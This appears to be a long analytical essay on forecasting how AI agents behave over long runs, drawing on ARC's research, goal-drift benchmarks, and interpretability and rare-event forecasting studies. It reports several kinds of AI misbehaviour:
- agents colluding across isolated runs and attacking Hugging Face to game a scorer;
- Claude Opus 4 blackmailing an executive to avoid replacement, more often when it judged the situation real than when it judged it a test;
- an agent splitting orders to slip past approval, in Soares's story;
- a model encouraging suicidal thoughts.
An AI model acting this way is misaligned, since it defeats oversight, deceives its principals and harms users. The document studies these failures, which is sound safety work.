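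The undecidability of the halting problem, described earlier, doesn't rule this out, because every program stops by the millionth step and the estimator only has to be right to within a tolerance. ARC shows that solving this case would solve the others, since a program can reproduce any network. It also considers a version it calls "arguably bold", in which the programs are random and nobody supplies explanations, so the estimator would have to search for structure by itself.

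An agent's run fits this description if someone can write a program that simulates the agent and everything it deals with. The program would contain the model, the harness and simulated customers. Its random inputs would determine every chance event, and it would output 1 if the agent ever wired money to a fraudster. The principle concerns averages over many runs, and it allows the estimator about as much time as simulating those runs would take. It wouldn't provide a faster way to find the outcome of any particular run, so it could be true even if every individual run is computationally irreducible.

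The May 2026 result on random networks is the furthest from the case of an agent, because each layer of those networks has its own random weights, whereas an agent uses the same weights at every step. Recurrent networks also reuse their weights, and ARC expects even random ones to be much harder to analyse than random MLPs. Recurrent networks can carry out any computation, and ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance. ARC suggests that solving random recurrent networks might be major progress towards the general problem.

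### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper on random networks, returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He presents ARC's work as a backup plan for that case and says it rests on two bets.

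Christiano's first bet is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is "very likely". For example, someone might simulate billiard balls and find, unexpectedly, that they spend more time on one side of the table. He argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their analysis to roughly match the experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a form of this belief the "no-coincidence principle". Christiano thinks neural networks look like an exception only because they are more complicated than anything people have explained before. Nobody can predict, for instance, how often GPT-5.6 will solve a given type of maths problem without running it.

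These explanations can be proofs or arguments from probability, like the earlier one for expecting that the Turing machine Antihydra never stops. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's programme, such arguments can fail, but a more sophisticated argument would then explain the failure. This makes the first bet hard to refute, because any unexplained case might only need a better argument.

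Christiano's second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. He gives this less than a 50% chance. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, finds much more complicated behaviour, so Christiano hopes it can also find the explanations.

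The historical argument for this is suggestive but weak, because it shows that people can usually explain what people find, and training finds things in a very different way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s record with trained networks is also discouraging so far. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC counts a model as explained once someone can estimate its loss (its average error) mechanistically. In the comments on his post, Christiano says that ARC can't yet do this even for the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". One commenter claimed to have explained a 432-parameter model from the collection, but most people can't check this because the tool they used isn't public.

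Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically for models trained on real data, and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

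He also says that success with a chess program would mean ARC could predict how often it beats another program from a given position, with less computing than it takes to play the games. The estimate should be lower in positions where the program wouldn't try to win, even though the explanation wouldn't contain the word "trying". This would go well beyond the AlphaZero argument discussed earlier, which relied mainly on having seen the program win. But Christiano notes that the prediction would require explanations of both players. By the same reasoning, predicting the shop agent's behaviour would require explanations of its customers as well.

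### Objections

A developer, or the training process itself, might produce weights that nobody can analyse. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, an estimator that had only the finished weights could learn no more from them than from running the model. ARC's *Mike's-Eye View* proposes that the estimator instead follow the whole of training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

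This is a good reply for a company that trains its own models, though Christiano's second bet is about whether such a company could afford it. It doesn't help a shop owner who has only the finished weights. The *Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into something an estimator can use, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

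Cumulant propagation also requires a formula for the inputs, and there isn't one for what customers write. ARC proposes learning about the inputs by sampling and using mechanistic analysis only for the model. For example, suppose order sizes follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown average. A forecaster could estimate the average from past orders, then calculate the agent's mean response over the whole curve. This is usually more accurate than averaging the agent's responses to the past orders.

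ARC considers sampling safe here because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped nature to fool them. That is reasonable for the sizes of honest orders, but much less so for fraudsters, who choose their messages to fool the agent. A new kind of fraud also won't appear in past messages, so the forecaster would need a model of the inputs broad enough to include it. ARC says it has spent very little time on real inputs.

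Commenters on Christiano's post raised three further problems that matter especially for long runs. One is that predicting a model's short-run behaviour is useful only if someone can tell which behaviour leads to catastrophe later. Christiano's replies to other commenters suggest a partial answer: a forecaster could estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, instead of asking whether one output looks bad. He accepts that this would miss a takeover hidden so well that no investigator would find it. For the shop, the estimator would also need a model of what happens between the agent's action and the investigation. For example, agreeing to buy onions in January is harmful only because of a law and what other people do about it.

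The commenters also asked what happens if a model keeps learning after release and its weights change. An explanation of the old weights might then be wrong. If ARC could update explanations throughout training, the same algorithm might keep working after release, but only if it could track every change to every copy of the model. Agents that save what they learn in notes instead of weights avoid this problem because the notes are part of the input, but the estimator would then have to predict which notes the agent will write.

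The last question was about agents that interact over long periods, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In principle, a group of agents is a larger computation. But an estimate for one agent that treats the others' messages as independent random inputs could be badly wrong, as the estimate of 10^−18 could be if the three conditions share a cause. If 1,000 shop agents read the same forum and one posts a message that persuades the rest to send money, the thefts are no longer independent, and the 63% calculated for independent steps no longer applies.

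## What happens to a forecast when the agent shapes its own later inputs?

The estimates in the last section are averages over a stated set of inputs. An engineer testing the shop agent might use a set of a thousand customer messages with short, tidy histories. By the third week of real use, the agent is reading its own notes, its earlier replies, and messages from customers who came back because of a discount it gave them. Its earlier steps helped produce these inputs, and the test set may contain nothing like them. The engineer can know exactly what the agent does with the test messages and still not know what it will do in that third week.

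### Two hundred small multiplications

Suppose the agent bases each new price partly on its last one, and starts 1% below the price its owner intended. If each step multiplies this gap by the same number, a, then the gap after n steps is a^n per cent.

If the gap starts at 1% and each step multiplies it by a = 1.02, the gap after 200 steps is 1% × 1.02^200, or about 52%, and the shop is selling at about half price. If a is 0.98, the gap shrinks to less than 0.02%, which is too small to notice.

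An engineer who measured *a* as 1.00, give or take 0.02, could describe a single step very accurately but could not predict which of these would happen. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about 3,000. If individual measurements of *a* vary by 10%, the engineer needs about 100 of them to reduce the uncertainty to 0.01, which is just enough to distinguish the two cases. Watching a longer stretch of the run is much easier, because after 35 steps the gap has either doubled or halved.

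Real gaps can't grow forever, so where they stop also matters. Suppose the agent's context holds its recent conversations, and its chance of giving a discount depends only on s, the share of those conversations in which it gave one. If the chance is 0.1 + 0.5s, the share settles at 20%, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Ignoring random variation, the share gets within one percentage point of 20% after new conversations have replaced all the old ones seven times, whatever the starting share.

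If the agent copies its own majority more strongly, the chance might be s²(3 − 2s). A share of 0%, 50% or 100% then stays constant, and any other share moves further from 50%. An agent that starts at 55% reaches 98% after seven replacements, and one that starts at 45% falls to 2%.

The first agent's runs converge on the same result from different starts, so a forecaster doesn't need to know how the month began. The second agent's runs diverge if they start near 50%, so a few early conversations can determine how the whole month goes. Once the share is well away from 50%, the forecaster can be confident about the rest of the month.

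### Agents that copy their own past

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal its user gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having four models each manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and stocks that served one goal did not serve the other. For 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, though none contained an explicit instruction to switch. The drift score was the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. If that share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

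When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore emissions.

The same emphatic wording was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch between goals. In a second test, the agent first pursued profit as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then had to recognise when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold.

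To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking quarters with a single meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, agents drifted further the more of these strings they had seen. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, as in the discount example. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

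All four models date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave newer models the profit goal and found essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. But we can't measure *a* from a run in which the agent never leaves its goal, because there is no gap for *a* to multiply, so the agent has to be started off course.

Menon and colleagues had each newer model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had moved away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had made no mistakes when they started afresh, generally moved further from the goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning typically recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. All the takeovers used the same history. The stronger models might never have produced such a history themselves, but they could encounter one in any system that passes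 work from a cheap model to an expensive one.

In another test, each model continued from its own history. It pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

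How an agent resolves conflicting goals at the start of a run seems to be a poor guide to how it behaves after 30 quarters of bad examples. Menon and colleagues also gave each model a goal in its standing instructions and a contradictory one in the first user message, to see which it followed. Qwen3-235B came third on this test, behind the two GPT-5 models, yet it readily adopted another agent's drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning did very badly on the test but resisted inherited drift better than Qwen did.

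### Businesses that feed on their own results

A business's profits and losses also change how much cash it has to trade with later. If the shop puts all its money into stock, $1,000 becomes about $52,000 after 200 days of 2% daily gains, or about $18 after 200 days of 2% daily losses. A small error in how the agent sets prices could account for the difference.

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was easy, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Even the best models had some runs that collapsed, for example after the agent misread a delivery schedule, and agents rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, which fits Arike and colleagues' finding that length alone does little damage.

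*AutoVend* (2026) describes several longer and more competitive versions built since then, including Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and its Arena, in which several agents run competing machines. It notes that an agent's final balance shows little about why it succeeded or failed, so some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions. Such tracing would also help a forecaster, because a business that lost money through one bad purchase has different prospects from one whose losses lead to further losses.

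### Conversations that drift and conversations that settle

When two copies of a model talk to each other, nearly all of each copy's input comes from the same model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, describes open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. The conversations usually turned to consciousness, then to elaborate expressions of gratitude and spiritual unity, and often ended in emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intended to train the model to behave this way.

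Anyone who has read a few of these conversations can forecast how the next one will end, but it would have been much harder to do so from single replies. A reply that is slightly warmer and more philosophical than the message before it looks like ordinary politeness, and the tendency becomes obvious only when the other speaker has it too. So even when runs converge predictably, someone who knows only the individual steps may not be able to tell in advance where they will converge.

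*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures a related kind of drift inside a network. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' activations. The characters' activations differed most along a direction with fantastical figures at one end and something like the models' usual helpful manner at the other. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation when a model behaved normally, minus the average when it was fully playing a character. A model's position on this axis is a single number that they could track through a conversation.

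They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved steadily away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI self-awareness. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues found little sign that a model that has begun to drift keeps going by itself. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just said. But the user was also responding to the model, so a conversation could still escalate through the user's replies. Predicting this drift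 requires forecasting the person as well as the model, because the drift might stop if the person switched to another subject, such as a spreadsheet.

A model's position on the axis is only a rough guide to harm. When the researchers assigned a model a character and then asked it a harmful question, the model's position after its first reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it gave a harmful answer. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

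Lu and colleagues also used the axis to limit drift. If h is the activations at one layer, v is the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed, they replaced h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis. If it is below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise the second term is zero and nothing changes. Applying this at several layers cut harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% in two of the models, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This creates an invariant like those described earlier, because the position can't fall below τ at those layers however long the conversation lasts. But the invariant only constrains activations, and the models still gave many harmful responses while it held.

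### Notes, guards and retraining

An agent that keeps notes can influence its own behaviour long after it has lost the context in which it wrote them. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day project in which an agent reproduced a published machine-learning result while a person checked in once a day. The agent's main model woke 211 times. It lost its context 47 times and resumed each time from files that recorded the current state, the plan and the person's past decisions. The weights never changed, but what the agent wrote early on affected what it did for the rest of the project.

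One of these was a rule that the smaller agents, which did most of the work, must not stop while a job they were supposed to watch was still running. Agents sometimes did this, which left expensive hardware idle. The rule was added to every agent's instructions after the first time, but it happened again. A guard was then added to the harness to prevent agents from stopping while their jobs were running, and the problem did not recur.

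The written rule changed the agents' input, and a forecaster would have needed to know how reliably they followed such rules. The guard changed F, the rule for each step, and made the forecast easy because the outcome no longer depended on the model's choices. Storing everything important in short files also helps a forecaster, who can read them. But this was a single project with no comparison run, and the agent referred 25 matters to the person in charge, so the project isn't evidence about what the agent would have done if left alone.

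An agent that could rewrite its own harness could remove a safeguard as easily as add one. As an earlier section explained, no general method can determine whether a system will stay safe through every such rewrite, but engineers can prevent the agent from changing particular parts. For example, Nijkamp and colleagues reserved a list of decisions for the person in charge.

Further training changes the model's weights. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. They used these directions to forecast how a set of training data would change the model's traits. They had the model write its own answers to the training questions, then measured how far the answers in the data differed from the model's along each direction. The larger the difference, the more the trait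 tended to change after training.

Here the forecaster predicts a change in F from the current weights and the training data, so the data must already exist. If a company regularly retrains the shop agent on its own conversations, next year's data will depend on how this year's training changes the agent, and the forecaster has to predict both the change and the data.

### Harmless thoughts and a harmful course

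Suppose the shop's owner has to approve any order above $500. The agent notices that large orders take a day longer than small ones, and knows that splitting a big job into parts often speeds things up. It replaces a $540 order with six orders of $90, which avoids the owner's check even though the agent never thought about the owner.

Nate Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, argues that advanced AI could come to deceive people in this way even if its developers had trained it to avoid deceptive thoughts. In his story, an AI sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. It notices that long or unusual instructions cause delays, which happen because the staff review them. Its training shuts down any thought about getting past that review. But a general-purpose part of the AI that fixes stalled reasoning treats the interruption as a fault and translates the problem into an abstract network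 of points and connections, a format that has worked well for strategy games.

The network now represents the staff as points and their tendency to check instructions as numbers. The best path the AI finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long instructions after a dozen shorter ones. The search doesn't trigger the trained aversion, which had never operated on problems in this format. Extending the aversion to this format might damage the AI's ability to play games or route network traffic.

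Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real AI to think this way. His main claim is that deceiving the staff really would help the AI reach its goal, and that a system good at discovering useful facts will have many ways to discover this one. Developers can train it to avoid the obvious ways, but they can't stop it from combining useful ideas in new ways without making it much less capable. The two solutions he sees are to build an AI whose goals deception wouldn't serve, or to make sure it never combines its ideas in ways that lead to deception. He thinks the second would require a very deep understanding of how the AI thinks.

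Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center replied to a draft that most people who want honest AI hope to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, rather than just penalise deceptive thoughts. He also asked why the AI would resort to an exotic method like a network search when there might be more ordinary ways to get past the block. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalising deception might be enough. He expected honest reporting to run into a similar problem, since an AI can understand its own reasoning without caring whether it reports it. He agreed that Xu's second question was fair.

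Some readers objected that the AI in the story wants to finish its experiments but has no comparable desire to be honest. If it had one, it could use the same ingenuity to search its plans for anything that might mislead the staff. Others doubted that training could produce such a desire. A concrete task is fairly easy to specify, but deception takes so many forms that penalizing known examples might teach the AI only a set of reflexes, which it would later treat as obstacles. The first group agreed that this could happen but didn't see why it had to.

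The objection about honesty seems right, because the story assumes an AI with only one strong goal. But Soares's point about forecasting doesn't depend on the story being likely. Approving each thought separately doesn't establish that the whole plan is acceptable, just as approving six $90 orders doesn't establish that the owner would approve a $540 total. In the shop, a running total of the day's orders would solve the problem if someone thought of it beforehand.

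Deception can also arise without thought or planning. *Thoughts on solving deep deception* discusses a researcher who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and removed the fast ones, until the population consisted of organisms that copied themselves more slowly during the test than outside it. He eventually succeeded by watching for faster copying outside the test and stopping it as it began. He did not need to understand how the organisms recognised the test.

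### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks, each meant to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, discovered that other agents were running at the same time, and found a way to exchange messages. More than 50 joined the main message board within hours. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

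The group organised itself in ways nobody had asked for. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed parts of them on. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. The group still hadn't found a general way to fool the automated scorer by the end of the period METR studied. METR also couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

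Much of this happened because the agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They had quickly found a way to produce the answers they were supposed to discover, but they spent days looking for ways to defeat the check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched such a check on. If each agent had worked alone, some would probably have tried the answer and found this out. But agents on the board warned newcomers not to even look at the answer, which kept the belief from being tested.

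The feedback was also very fast. When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90% of them soon joined. Many recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group. Unlike in Soares's story, the reasoning was often explicit, and someone reading a single agent's transcript could have seen that the agent was doing something it shouldn't. The transcript of an agent working alone would have given much less warning of a campaign by hundreds of agents.

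Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). A forecaster who tested agents one at a time might have learned that they cheat when a task is impossible and like to help other agents. To learn what they would do together, the forecaster would have had to show an agent a message board already full of other agents' plans, an input that only other agents could have produced. According to METR, OpenAI later said that its agents had already been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack.

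## Can a long run be forecast without understanding the steps?

People can predict what others will do months ahead without knowing anything about neurons. If a friend has booked a flight to Lisbon for 3 May, she will probably be in Lisbon on 4 May, though nobody could list the movements that get her there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. The forecaster treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

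Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with the physical stance, which predicts from a system's material and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts from what the system is built to do. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven, without looking inside it, is taking the design stance, and will be wrong if a spring is broken. The intentional stance ignores even more detail and predicts that the system will do what gets it what it wants. It is quicker, but it fails if the system wants something other than what the predictor assumed, or isn't competent enough to get what it wants.

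Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, observed that the outcome of a stronger player's moves can be easier to predict than the moves themselves. If he could predict every move Garry Kasparov would make, he could play as well as Kasparov. He can't, but he can still be confident that Kasparov would beat him. The AlphaZero reply to Park, described earlier, uses the same idea.

Chess results are unusually easy to forecast without understanding each move, because the rules define winning and Elo ratings measure strength from past results alone. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−400/400)), or about 91% of the available points, and calculating this doesn't require knowing how either player thinks. The shop agent has no such rating, and its instruction to make a profit predicted its behaviour poorly.

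### Failures that a small test doesn't show

Statistics can sometimes help when neither a goal nor a track record does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment without analysing the network. Suppose the shop's owner sends the agent 1,000 scam messages and it refuses them all. The observed failure rate is zero, but the model assigns a probability to every token, so a tester can calculate how likely each message was to produce a particular harmful reply. The chance might be one in a trillion for one message and one in a million for another.

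The highest of these chances tends to rise in a regular way as the number of messages grows. If p is the chance for one message, its score is ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a straight line for the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = b − cψ

S(ψ) is the share of messages that score above ψ. The researchers find b and c by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n messages, the highest score should be near the level that only one message in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives

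ψ(n) = (ln n + b)/c

Each tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies ln p by the same fraction, where p is the highest chance among those messages. Suppose p is 10^−8 among 100 messages and 10^−6 among 1,000. The exponent has been multiplied by three-quarters, from −8 to −6. Multiplying it by three-quarters again gives a forecast of 10^−4.5, or about one in 32,000, for 10,000 messages. Doing so once more gives about one in 2,400 for 100,000 messages.

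Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest chance of success among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very wrong. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the misses were typically out by a factor of more than a thousand. The method underestimated the highest chance in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

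In another test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave a model various jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the small test had raised that chance above 50%, which is when a forecast matters most.

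These are useful forecasts of events the tester hasn't seen. But they extended over at most three orders of magnitude, and the test requests came from the same source as the later ones. The owner could apply the method to long runs by treating each way a month might begin as a "message" and a theft at any point in the month as the harmful reply. Token probabilities don't directly give the chance of a theft, so the owner would have to simulate each month many times. Fraudsters who learned from their failures would also stop sending the kinds of message the owner had tested.

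### Matching abilities to demands

Forecasting ordinary success is easier, because there is more data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that rates every question on 18 scales for what it demands of whoever answers it. The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding what other people believe. A language model assigns the ratings, from 0 to 5 or more, by following written rubrics. For example, if Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, the question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

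A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, it will probably fail, because the question demands 4 where the model has only 2. For their actual forecasts, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on the ratings and on how easy each answer was to guess. They did this for 15 language models and about 16,000 questions, and compared the results with two methods that learn directly from the question's text. The table gives AUROC, the measure described earlier, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1:

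| What was new to the forecaster | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Averaged word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings helped most on the least familiar questions. The predicted chances of success were also accurate on average, typically differing from the observed success rate by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery had too few very hard questions to show where strong models fail. The battery also had few tasks in which a model acts and responds to results, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026,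 according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

Like the failure monitors that mostly detect difficult tasks, these ratings can't distinguish two attempts at the same question. They also describe what a model can do, which may differ from what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes measuring propensities as well. Forecasting the shop's profit for the month requires knowing both whether the model can calculate a profit margin, which is a capability, and whether it tends to give way to disappointed customers, which is a propensity.

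### Why good test results may not carry over

Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student in AI safety, argued in 2020 that developers should be able to judge in advance whether a system could cause human extinction and might try to. He doubted that testing would be enough. Nobody can simulate every situation that the head of Amazon might face, for instance, and a deployed system influences which situations it faces. People also change their behaviour in response to the system, sometimes to exploit it.

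A system could even behave well until it saw a signal that no tester can produce. Filan's example was the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody has published these factors, so they would never appear in training, but they might appear in the world years later. Testing the system on more messages wouldn't reveal what it was waiting for, but someone who understood the network might find the part that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, even without knowing the factors.

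Filan therefore wanted to judge systems by structural facts, meaning those that people can easily establish before a system runs. He rejected defining an agent as something people predict best by assuming it pursues a goal, a definition close to Dennett's intentional stance. Whether a system fits this definition depends partly on who is observing, and the observer has to watch the system run, by which time it may already be dangerous.

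Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a more general reason for examining a network's internal computation. Two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on other inputs. Suppose two shop agents turn down every unprofitable discount during training, one by comparing the price with the cost and the other by refusing any message that contains the word "discount". If a customer then asks whether the agent can do any better on the price, the second agent's rule doesn't apply, so it may agree to sell at a loss.

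More training data can help, but training may favour the wrong solution for a while even when the data point to the right one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues illustrate this with a result from Bayesian statistics. Let d be the extra average error of a simple solution, and c the extra complexity of a more accurate one. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is roughly

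c ln n − dn

With invented values of c = 10 and d = 0.01, the simple solution remains more probable until about 9,100 examples. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, so the calculation shows a possible mechanism but doesn't predict what any real network will learn. In one experiment with small networks, training approached a simpler solution first and a more complex one later, but the simpler solution was the one that worked on new problems.

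The argument shows that good training results don't determine later behaviour, but not that studying the network's internals is the only remedy. A tester who suspects that an agent is reacting to the word "discount" can test this by sending a message without it. It is hard to think of the right message, and understanding the network could suggest which ones to try.

There is also direct evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, Claude Opus 4 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. In one version, researchers told it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs when it concluded that it was a test. This is only a correlation, and what the model wrote may not reflect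 what drove its choice. Later that year, Anthropic suppressed activations linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which is better evidence of a causal effect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also acted on a mistaken belief about how the scorer worked.

An agent's ability to recognise tests is a particular problem for statistical forecasts, because running more tests doesn't remove it. If the shop agent recognises every simulated fraud as a test, a million simulated frauds will give a precise estimate of how it behaves in simulations, but that estimate may be wrong for real fraud.

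### The laptop argument

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Filan that analysing networks was useful, but he didn't expect it to prevent disasters by letting developers understand a finished system and decide whether to release it. He said that despite his training in computer science, he didn't understand how a laptop works in the sense Filan seemed to require. He would be shocked if anyone could explain how a laptop loads a website, down to the individual gates (the tiny circuits that carry out logical operations). People rely on laptops anyway. Engineers also designed laptops to be understandable, whereas nobody designed the networks that training produces.

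Shah also worried about the cost. He estimated that researchers had spent roughly ten person-years studying one image classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the roughly $50 it cost to train the network. Filan agreed that even 100 times the training cost would probably be too much, but he expected later efforts to be cheaper because researchers would know what to look for.

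Filan replied that people can understand a laptop without following every gate. They need to understand only the intermediate parts, such as memory and the processor, and how these combine, and different people can understand different parts. They can treat the remaining gate errors as a small random error rate. Shah then dropped the example, saying he had only meant to show how hard the task was. He suggested that a fairer comparison might be giving a laptop to nineteenth-century scientists, though he thought this overstated the difficulty.

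Shah also objected that abstractions leak, meaning that details left out of a simplified account sometimes matter. Even programmers who write every line of a program themselves still write bugs. Filan hoped that retraining each part of a network to match the simplified account of that part would leave only unrelated errors, which would make the system less effective but not catastrophic.

Relying on a simplified account is reasonable when its errors are accidental, but an adversary can look for cases where it fails. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could change data in a computer's memory without permission by repeatedly reading nearby rows. The usual assumption that reading one memory location doesn't change others was correct for almost every purpose except security. A fraudster could similarly search for the one kind of message for which an otherwise good account of the shop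 agent predicts the wrong behaviour.

Filan's answer still seems right about what counts as understanding. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI with steam engines, which engineers improved by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made theory necessary. That theory, thermodynamics, describes an engine with quantities like temperature and pressure, without tracking each molecule. But engineers had to discover which quantities mattered, and nobody has a comparable list for language models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

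### Forecasting from how the agent was trained

A forecaster might be able to predict an agent's goals from its training, without analysing its network or waiting to see what it does. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with 298 small agents in mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and many then learned to reach a different one. An agent that has only seen red crosses might be pursuing redness, crosses or both, and its training score can't show which. The researchers therefore put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

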